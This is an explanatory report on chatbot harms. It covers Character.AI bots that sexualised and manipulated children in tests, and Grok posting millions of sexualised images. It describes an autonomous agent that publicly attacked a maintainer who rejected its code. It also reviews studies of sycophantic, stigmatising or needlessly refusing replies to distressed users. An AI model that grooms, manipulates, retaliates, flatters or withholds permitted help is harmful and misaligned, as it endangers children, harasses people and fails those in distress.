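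The most detailed test is ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which the campaign group produced with another, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They used accounts registered to minors and also stated the child's age in the chat, so the system had two signs that it was dealing with a child. They talked to 50 popular characters for about 50 hours in all and logged 669 harmful replies:

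- grooming and sexual exploitation: 296
- emotional manipulation: 173
- violence and harm to self or others: 98
- mental health risks: 58
- racism and hate speech: 44

The first group included simulated sexual acts between adult characters and the supposed children. Several characters told the children to hide the relationship from their parents. When testers took a break, many characters sent messages asking them to come back.

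These results show that the protections for minors failed repeatedly, but "one harmful reply every five minutes" does not measure how often real children receive such replies. The testers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They also chose which characters to approach, and after a 15-minute first chat they continued only with the 26 that gave lively, inventive replies. A child who used a homework helper might have seen no harmful replies.

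Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found that Character.AI's protections for teenagers were easy to get around. According to Fortune (2025), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The character had taken part in more than 3,000 conversations.

The lawsuits describe real children, but their claims are allegations. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) reports on a suit by the parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13. It alleges that she wrote "quit it" after a character sent her a graphic message, and that the messages went on, with descriptions of non-consensual acts. CBS News counted at least six families suing the company, its founders and Google, which has the right to use its technology. Google replied that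 Character.AI designed and managed its own models. (Failures to help suicidal users are a separate problem, treated later.)

Courts have tested little of this. A mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI settled several suits early in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). On 8 January, Kentucky then became the first state to sue a chatbot company over such harms (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). The state alleges that weak age checks and filters exposed minors to sexualised chats.

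Other companion services besides Character.AI also have weak controls. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that Nomi and Chub AI were not checking user messages and bot replies across all their models, and that Chai was not checking all of its output. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

### What the company changed

Character.AI's early changes did not change the basic product. Michigan Public (2024) reported that after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death, in October 2024, the company added a pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline and took steps against "sensitive and suggestive content" for teenagers. In March 2025 it offered parents a weekly summary of their child's use, including the time spent with each character. ParentsTogether Action ran its tests after these measures, and the harmful replies it recorded are good evidence that the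 measures were not enough.

Later in 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2026 the company announced it would monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another.

A ban removes the risk only for minors the company can identify. In August 2025, Character.AI did not verify ages, and testers posing as a 12-year-old got in by using an account registered to a 13-year-old. The 669 harmful replies predate the ban, so they don't show how well it works.

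### Character.AI after the bankruptcy

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms the date and the company's plan to sell all or most of its assets. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company kept the service running, but warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

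On 2 December, Character.ai announced the result of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. As of 5 December, neither sale is final. A court hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

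The dispute over the sale of Character.AI users' chats has been mostly about privacy. Duncan (2026) describes a coalition of states' objection in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. The chats come from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and under the plan the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete them. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. If a character drew a child into sexual conversation, the sale could give a stranger the record of it.

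Character.AI now says that it won't transfer under-18s' accounts, or data associated with them, to the buyer. That is a substantial concession, but like the ban on open-ended chat, it may miss a 14-year-old who registered as an adult. The announcement doesn't explain what happens to chats that a user who is now 18 wrote at 15. It says the buyer is committed to high safety standards but doesn't list which existing restrictions the buyer must keep.

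## How are AI systems used to harass other people, and who is liable?

Unlike users of Replika and Character.AI, victims of AI-assisted harassment often never used the program themselves, because someone else used it to harass them. The largest case again involves Grok, which had posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025. Around New Year 2026, Grok fulfilled public requests to undress people in photographs, and within days it had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Victims, American states and European regulators are now trying to establish who is liable for such images.

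### What generation changes for a harasser

AI systems let harassers write threats and doctor photographs in less time, and make convincing fake nudes with less skill. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony from a hearing on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. One woman testified that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and create a pornographic fake "in the time it takes to walk between classes". She and the two other women who testified had all been targeted by the same man, a trusted friend. One of them said he had made images of more than 80 other women and had used a family photo from her private Facebook account, and another missed two months of work.

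AI has also made harassing text faster to write. Someone who wants to send a colleague 200 differently worded insults would need ten hours at three minutes each, but a language model can draft them in minutes. Because the wording varies, a spam filter that looks for repeated messages catches fewer of them. If the harasser gives the model the colleague's public posts, it can mention her employer, her street or her children, which makes a threat more frightening. The evidence is much better for images than for text, where the argument rests mainly on what models can do, not on counts of victims.

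### Who picks the target, and who publishes?

Responsibility depends partly on how much the user, the company and the program each contributed.

| Situation | Who picks the target | What creates the abuse | How it reaches others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses a tool | The user | The model, on request | The user sends or posts it |
| A platform publishes the tool's output | The user | The platform's own model, on request | The company's automated account posts it |
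| An agent acts with little supervision | Possibly the agent | The model, perhaps without a request | The agent posts it through accounts its operator set up |

In *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, Silverman (2026) describes a Pennsylvania schoolboy who allegedly used an app to make sexualised videos of five girls. According to the mother of one of the girls, he faced a harassment charge and the authorities offered him a diversion programme. The app's developer provided the tool but did not choose the girls or show the videos to anyone.

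### How Grok came to undress people in public

Grok could edit images before the winter of 2025. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) reports that fifteen groups called for an investigation of its image generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025. The generator was then part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

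In December 2025, the company made image generation and editing available to all users, according to a lawsuit Virginia later filed. On X, a stranger could reply to a woman's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok posted the altered picture as a public reply. The stranger needed no skill or other software, and the woman's followers could see the result. Anyone else reading the thread could also see that such requests worked.

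*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many. Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. His post probably sped up a trend that had already begun, but the wider release of Grok's editing tool that month must explain part of the rise.

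### How many images were sexualised?

The two main estimates come from the *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
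| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

The *Times* used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether those images were sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH used AI-assisted analysis on its sample and scaled up the result:

estimated total = (sexualised images in sample / sample size) × all images posted

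The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's counts. CCDH classed 12,995 images in a sample of 20,000 as sexualised, which extrapolates to about 3 million in total. It found 101 that appeared to show children, which extrapolates to about 23,000.

With a sample this large, chance could throw off the 65% by less than one percentage point. Chance matters more for the smaller count, because a random sample containing 101 such images is consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

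The definition is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear, so its total would include a man who asked to see himself in swimming trunks. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, CCDH did not assess whether people had consented. The three million figure counts images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in hundreds of them. However, both estimates leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

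CCDH is at odds with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the scale is not in serious doubt, because the *Times* counted more cautiously and still found well over a million images.

### The restrictions that followed

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". That is a fair criticism of the principle, but Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly.

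On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Afterwards Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The change excluded Grok's separate app and website, which did not restrict image generation to subscribers until March. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that later Reuters tests found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

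### An AI agent that attacked a programmer

An agent is a program that uses a language model to act on its own over many steps, for example by browsing the web, writing code and publishing posts. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, wrote on his blog that an agent had published a post attacking him by name. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh had rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked into his past work and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice, insecurity and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

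Someone claiming to be the agent's operator then came forward anonymously. This person said that the agent was an experiment run with very little supervision, and that nobody had ordered the post or read it before it appeared. They also shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down.

The operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part, and only complete logs of their messages to the agent could show whether they suggested the attack. Even if their account is true, they gave the agent a combative character and a place to publish, then sent it into projects where volunteers reject contributions every day, so a public quarrel was foreseeable. The case shows that an agent can produce a personal attack that apparently no user requested, but it does not show how often this happens.

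Shambaugh would have a weak legal case in many jurisdictions. A program can't be sued, and an anonymous operator is hard to find. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure is closer to opinion. Harassment laws often require repeated conduct. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether the operator and developer had taken reasonable care, which fits the case better than asking whether anyone acted with malice.

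### Should the user pay, or the company?

Users who make illegal images are the most obvious wrongdoers, and the company behind Grok wants the law to focus on them. *Grok stories*, by Masnick and Bode, reports that the company sued one of its users in July 2026. The company relied on a clause in its terms of service that makes users cover its losses, and asked that he pay for lawsuits brought by his victims. It also said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

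Masnick has long held that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do with a tool. The argument for this is that the user picks the victim and knows whether she consented. But he finds it hard to take a lawsuit against users seriously when it comes from a company whose owner had promoted the trend.

If only users were liable, many victims would get no compensation. The Minnesota Attorney General cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. Few individuals could pay for harm on this scale, and users can't fix the product. In one lawsuit, a girl from Wyoming says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. The suit alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If that is true, stronger safeguards might have prevented many of the images. Bhardwaj (2026) argues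 in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies accountable.

Several groups of victims are trying to hold AI developers liable. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women against Grok's maker or move it to Texas. SpaceX, which now owns Grok's maker, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, according to the Minnesota Attorney General.

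### The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX, X Corp. and xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) under state consumer-protection law. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, also relies on consumer-protection law.

Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was falling behind, and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. Virginia also calls X's assurances in January misleading, because users could still make the images in the separate app.

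Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate adversarial testing before release, adequate filters and independent evaluation. It also notes that the reports of suspected child exploitation xAI and X Corp. sent to the national CyberTipline rose 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The timing fits Oregon's case, but the increase is weak evidence on its own, since reports can also rise because a company searches more thoroughly, and X hosts plenty of material that Grok didn't make. Oregon's more damaging allegation is that fewer than 13,500 of the over 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the start of 2025 initially gave investigators enough information to act on.

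Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that both states also want court orders against the alleged practices and the return of illegal profits.

The company replied that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. It blamed users who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards. It said it had promptly tightened its protections and that classifiers now check every prompt before an image is generated and every image afterwards.

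This reply may be accurate about the most explicit images, but it does not fit the flood of images in January, when a short public request was often enough. On 14 January the company announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, which implies that the system had been accepting such requests without being tricked. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

### Inquiries in the European Union and Britain

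The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Regulators can enforce this duty without showing that a company meant to harm anyone or proving a case for each victim. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had met this duty before it deployed Grok's features. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

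The British regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation of X in January. On 14 October it announced a new phase, in which it will decide whether X met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It narrowed the rest of the inquiry to illegal content and complaint handling, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and users who had not verified their age. Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok at the same time.

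Such duties are a better fit for a design failure than a lawsuit over a single picture, but they depend on how quickly a regulator acts. Nine months after the images appeared, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Canada's Privacy Commissioner was faster, finding in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### What the Take It Down Act covers

The main new federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Illinois Attorney General, who joined other states in pressing xAI to honour such requests, noted that this requirement would become enforceable in May 2026, four months after the Grok images peaked.

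The criminal part fits a vengeful ex-partner well but an automated account less well, since prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the company knowingly published the image. The removal duty avoids this problem because the company learns of the image from the removal request. But the duty starts only after publication, and the victim has to find the image first. The company then has 48 hours to remove it. At the rate CCDH estimated for January, about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would post about 547,000 more in that time.

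Also, the Act's definition of an intimate image mostly requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it, as do written insults and threats.

### Does Section 230 protect what a company's own model wrote?

Americans can rarely sue a website over what its users post because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. The law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user makes a fake nude in another program and posts it on X, Section 230 protects X from most claims over the post, though not from federal criminal law. Whether an image or sentence from X's own chatbot also comes from "another" provider is an open question.

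Supporters of protecting AI companies from liability argue that the user supplied the photograph, chose the victim and gave the order, and the model only carried it out. Courts have often protected services that offer neutral tools, even when people misuse them. Supporters also fear that without protection, companies would refuse many lawful requests or release only the blandest models, because any of billions of outputs could lead to a lawsuit.

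The argument against protection is that the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and a user who types six words about a bikini does not draw the resulting picture. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that content an AI composes might fall outside it.

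The case against Section 230 protection looks stronger for Grok's images, since the company's model produced the harmful part, and stronger still for an agent's attack that nobody requested. Protection makes more sense where a chatbot quotes a user's post word for word, and a summary would be a hard case in between. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) describes X using Section 230 to challenge Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes. That dispute concerns spreading deepfakes, so it offers little guidance on material from X's own model.

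Consumer-protection suits may partly avoid the problem, because a company that falsely tells customers its safeguards work has made that statement itself. This could be one reason the states chose such suits.

### How far does free-speech law protect the output?

Congress can amend Section 230, but the First Amendment also limits what Congress and the states can do. The most direct test of those limits so far is Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which took effect on 1 August 2026 and allows fines of $500,000 per violation. The ban applies if a tool adds a realistic "intimate part" to an image of an identifiable person. xAI asked a federal court to block it, arguing that it would punish platforms even if they had taken state-of-the-art steps to prevent abuse (Mealey's, *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota 'Nudification' Law*, 2026).

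In an interview for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), law professor Jeff Kosseff described the strengths of each side and said he thinks xAI has strong arguments. The ban applies even if the company didn't know about the image, tried to prevent it, or had the consent of the person shown. It has no exception for satire of public officials, and it counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. A company facing the law's fines might withdraw lawful features along with harmful ones, and xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to Musk and nudification apps, also describes the law as too broad. The US Justice Department largely supported xAI's free-speech arguments, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

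Minnesota replies that the speech rights at stake belong to xAI's users, not xAI. It adds that the company accepts the state's compelling interest in stopping such images and could adjust its tool. Kosseff sees intimate fakes as easier to regulate than the political deepfakes covered by a California law that a court largely blocked. He says nobody disputes that states may regulate intimate images of children. He expects courts to weigh the interests of companies, users who write prompts and people who receive the results.

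Minnesota's law is vulnerable because it is broad, but its breadth also makes it useful to victims. It includes the inner thigh, so it could cover many of the bikini edits that the federal Act probably misses. Allowing edits the person had consented to would answer one of the main objections, but companies would then need a way to check consent.

AI-written text raises the same problem, though no photograph is involved. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. If the output counts as speech, the usual exceptions to free-speech protection for true threats and defamation would still apply, though these often depend on the speaker's state of mind.

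Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the Minnesota law while the case continues. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex". He ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. The company appealed the same day.

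## Why do automated replies hurt people who are grieving or distressed?

Gemini's message to the Michigan student was openly abusive, but polite automated replies can also hurt people in distress. In customer service, the cause is often a script or rule written with other customers in mind. Language models can respond to the details of a message, and readers often rate their replies as kinder than those of professionals. But the models also mishandle distress, sometimes in ways that show only after many messages.

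### Sales scripts and keyword rules

In 2025 Regan Walsh of Columbus, Ohio, phoned a cable company to close the account of her mother, who had died at 89. A human-sounding AI assistant named Mary said it was sorry for her loss, then asked whether she would like to add any services to the account. Walsh pressed buttons until she reached a human agent and had to explain the death again. He was warm and said he hoped she was taking care of herself, then asked her the same question about extra services (Star Tribune, *We're sorry for your loss*, 2025).

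The agent's question suggests that the problem was the company's script, not the machine. Amas Tenumah, a customer-service consultant, says companies drill agents to keep revenue coming in and to follow the script. Few callers report a death, so agents get little practice with such calls. A better language model with the same instructions would probably have expressed condolences more gracefully and then made the same offer.

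Walsh's other problems had different causes. Apparently the human agent received nothing she had told the assistant. After she had returned the equipment and shown a death certificate, the company billed the account again, and four months after the cancellation it still owed her $156. The review by Shelby and colleagues describes maternity advertisements that appeared after a miscarriage. Missing information explains these too, if the app had no record that the pregnancy had ended.

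A rule can also cause a chatbot to misinterpret a customer's words. In January 2025 David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, asked a chatbot at the British bank Virgin Money whether he could merge two savings accounts. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bot told him not to use "words like that" and warned that it might end the chat. It had apparently treated the bank's own name as an insult. The likely cause was a list of banned words, though Virgin Money said there was "more at work" than a single word and did not say what. The bank removed the bot, an older one with basic language processing. Its newer chatbot, Redi, did not repeat the mistake.

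Birch was only asking about his savings. The same false positive would do more damage to a widow who swears while describing how her husband died, because the bot would reprimand her and threaten to end the chat. If the bot were her only way to reach the bank, she would have nobody to complain to.

These causes leave different traces:

| Cause | What the customer meets | A sign that this is the cause |
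|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | A sales offer after a death | Human agents make the same offer |
| Keyword rule or crude classifier | A reprimand for harmless words | Changing one word changes the reply |
| Missing information | Repeated questions, or bills for a dead person | Another part of the company already knows |
| No route to a person | The same menu again and again | Nothing the customer says or types leads to staff |

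A language model that processes the whole message is less likely to misinterpret it because of one word, but it can fail in other ways over a long conversation.

### When the user gets angrier

At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, reported how five models coped with increasingly emotional users. No real users took part. The researchers simulated them as follows:

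1. They selected 298 conversations from ProsocialDialog, a public collection of dialogues about troubling behaviour. These covered six kinds of situation, from serious crimes to harmless chat.
2. GPT-4o drew up a profile of the user in each conversation, including their emotional vocabulary, their attitude to the assistant and what they seemed to want.
3. A language model played that user in a new conversation, following instructions that changed in five phases.

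In the first phase the user brings up a morally awkward situation with mild detachment. They then begin to judge others and disown responsibility, grow angry or scornful, challenge the assistant directly, and finally restate their position with weary finality. The phase depends on how far the conversation has got:

position = number of the current turn / total number of turns

Each phase covers a fifth of the conversation, so in a six-turn conversation the first four messages each have their own phase and the last two share the fifth. A separate emotion classifier did detect peaks in anger and disgust around the third and fourth messages. Without the phases, the average emotion hardly changed.

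The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two small models tuned for considerate or emotional conversation, Cosmo-3B and Emotional-LLaMA-8B. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.5 scored them again, and three people rated 70 of the conversations as a check. GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated fairly well with the human ratings (Spearman 0.65), but its ethical guidance scores correlated only weakly (0.34).

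Every model scored higher for a respectful tone than for empathy. GPT-4o's own replies averaged 8.4 for tone and 7.4 for empathy, and Llama-3-8B's averaged 7.8 and 6.5. Emotional-LLaMA, which is Llama-3-8B with extra training in emotional support, scored 6.8 for empathy, a gain that Deng and colleagues attribute to the training. But Gemini, the other judge, scored both models about 6.1, so the gain may reflect how GPT-4o scores replies. Both judges scored Emotional-LLaMA lower than Llama-3-8B for ethical guidance.

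The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for specific failures in 2,980 conversations, which paired every profile with every model, once with the five phases and once without. Their text mentions seven kinds of failure, but their list has eight. These are the shares of GPT-4o's conversations that contained each one:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Without phases | With phases |
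|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusal | Gives the same refusal again and again | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Missed escalation | Answers growing anger with a flat stock reply | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| Superficial empathy | Says it is sorry, then gives generic advice or a lecture | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| Inconsistent guidance | Calls the matter minor, then demands full responsibility | 13.4% | 22.1% |
| Agreement with excuses | Accepts that the damage hardly matters | 9.1% | 17.1% |
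| Avoiding responsibility | Recommends a doctor when the user asks about blame | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| Abstract moralising | Praises integrity without discussing the situation | 20.1% | 23.8% |
| Empathy or ethics at the other's expense | Comforts and excuses, or condemns and ignores feelings | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| At least one of these | | 64.4% | 76.8% |

The share of conversations in which Llama-3-8B failed at least once rose from 78.9% to 90.9%. The two specialised models failed in more than 96% of conversations in both conditions, so their rates could not rise much.

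The phases mainly made GPT-4o's moral advice less stable. Superficial empathy became slightly less common and repeated refusals stayed the same, so the study offers little evidence that a model becomes less sympathetic as a user gets angrier. Because the study labelled whole conversations rather than single replies, it also can't show in which phase a failure occurred.

Gemini seems to apply the labels too readily. It found a missed escalation in nearly half of the conversations without phases, although the average user's emotion barely rose in them. Three people reviewed 100 labelled conversations, and at least two of them approved 92% of the labels. But approving a label is easier than choosing one independently, and the reviewers' agreement beyond chance was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect), partly because they approved nearly all the labels.

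These simulated users were also evasive or hostile. One had broken a vase in a shop, walked out, and wanted to hear that it didn't matter. A bereaved person rarely needs moral guidance, so most of the ethical failures don't apply to grief, though the last kind comes closest. In one example, the user says that pills made them lose control and asks whether they are to blame, and the assistant replies that illegal behaviour can never be justified. Even if the principle is right, the assistant ignores what the user has just disclosed.

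### Sympathy that would fit any message

*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which 82 young adults in Korea chatted with GPT-4o about 33 questions from a procedure that psychologists use to bring strangers closer together. The questions start with light subjects and become more personal, and GPT-4o answered them too. Some participants had a chatbot whose personality resembled their own, while others had one with opposite or moderate traits. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot after each of three stages, which lasted about 15 minutes each, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

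The first experiment had 29 participants and used GPT-4o's ordinary replies. One participant wrote that staying home during the pandemic had left them quite depressed, and that the time off afterwards had also been difficult. GPT-4o replied that they had been through a lot and that it was glad they now enjoyed their club activities, then asked whether to move on to the next question. Another participant said nearly every reply ended with that question, and complained that the chatbot picked keywords out of their answers and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements".

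Each of these replies might seem kind on its own, but participants noticed the problem when they got the same sympathy whatever they said. Even so, they felt closer to their partner with each stage, perhaps because talking about personal matters brings people closer even when the partner responds clumsily.

In the second experiment, with 53 new participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite each draft before showing it. The rewrites were meant to sound more natural and to offer empathy only where the user's concern matched the chatbot's persona. Stiff, formal wording almost vanished. Closeness after the first stage averaged 2.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 in the first experiment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the third stage.

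Meanwhile, expressions of agreement had increased by 72%. Of the 16 participants whose chatbot resembled them, 10 found it too positive or agreeable to seem sincere, compared with 1 of 13 in the first experiment. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive". The rule about matching concerns probably backfired. A persona that resembles the user shares most of the user's concerns, so the rule seldom limited the chatbot's sympathy.

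Ten out of 16 is a result from a small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The two experiments also used different people, and the rewriting instructions changed several things together, so the study can't show which change caused the extra agreement. The participants were not in crisis, and they mostly reported irritation. Still, the study shows that a chatbot can sound more natural without paying closer attention, and that people may need more than one stage of conversation to notice.

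A model's readiness to agree can also interfere with how it recognises emotion. Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, gave three older or smaller models a conversation with someone seeking help and an exaggerated or weakened description of that person's feelings. The models disagreed less often when the description began with "Clearly" than when it was phrased as an open question. The exaggerated descriptions are the better test because agreeing with a weakened one isn't always a mistake, as a person in despair may also be "uncertain".

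### Frightening medical answers

A reply can give useful information in an insensitive way. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which volunteers received a medical scenario and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ what to do. In one, the user presented herself as an exhausted 26-year-old new mother who got out of breath easily. The chatbot answered that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack, listed further symptoms, and recommended that she seek medical advice. It did not acknowledge how this might sound to her or ask anything that could have clarified how much danger she was in. It suggested anaemia, among other conditions, only after she mentioned nearly fainting and looking pale.

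In another conversation, a user described severe abdominal pain. The chatbot first called the symptoms "likely to be short-lived". After the user mentioned repeated vomiting, it called them a cause for concern without explaining the change. The user asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it could find no information about urgency.

Two experts rated such conversations on a scale that medical schools use in admissions to measure how applicants deal with patients. GPT-4o got the top rating for lack of hostility in all four conversations, but for sensitivity it got one positive rating, two neutral and one negative. Llama 3 got two positive and two negative ratings for sensitivity. The models sometimes said they were sorry, but typically at the first mention of a symptom and not when they raised an alarming possibility.

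The experts rated only 12 of the 1,800 available conversations. They chose the longest ones from two scenarios, and a conversation may be long because the chatbot kept failing to answer. The volunteers were also acting out a scenario, so the raters had to imagine the fear a real patient would feel. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often models do this, but the examples are convincing. They also show that the user with abdominal pain needed an answer about urgency more than another apology.

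Cautious refusals can protect a company from giving bad advice, but they can also leave distressed people without the help they are looking for. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a comparison of chatbots by the research organisation RAND, in which ChatGPT declined to answer directly when asked about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The RAND researchers had classed that question as low-risk.

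### Stigma and dangerous agreement

Some companies offer chatbots as therapists. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are fit for that role, using GPT-4o, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 2. The researchers summarised professional guidelines for therapists in the system prompt to give the models the best chance.

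One experiment used questions from a long-running American survey to measure stigma in language models. The models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles. They then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would work closely with the person or expected the person to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. Every model except the smallest Llama 3.1 showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. No model showed stigma towards the people with only everyday troubles.

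The contrast with everyday troubles makes it unlikely that the models were unfriendly to everyone. But another question asked whether the person could marry into the family, which makes little sense for a program. Moore and colleagues also accept that survey answers may not predict behaviour, so a model that answers "unwilling" might still treat a user with schizophrenia considerately.

The other experiment tested behaviour more directly. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five problems: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. For each message, the team decided what a suitable reply had to do or avoid. For instance, if someone says they are dead, the reply should tell them they are probably alive. GPT-4o checked the replies against these narrow requirements.

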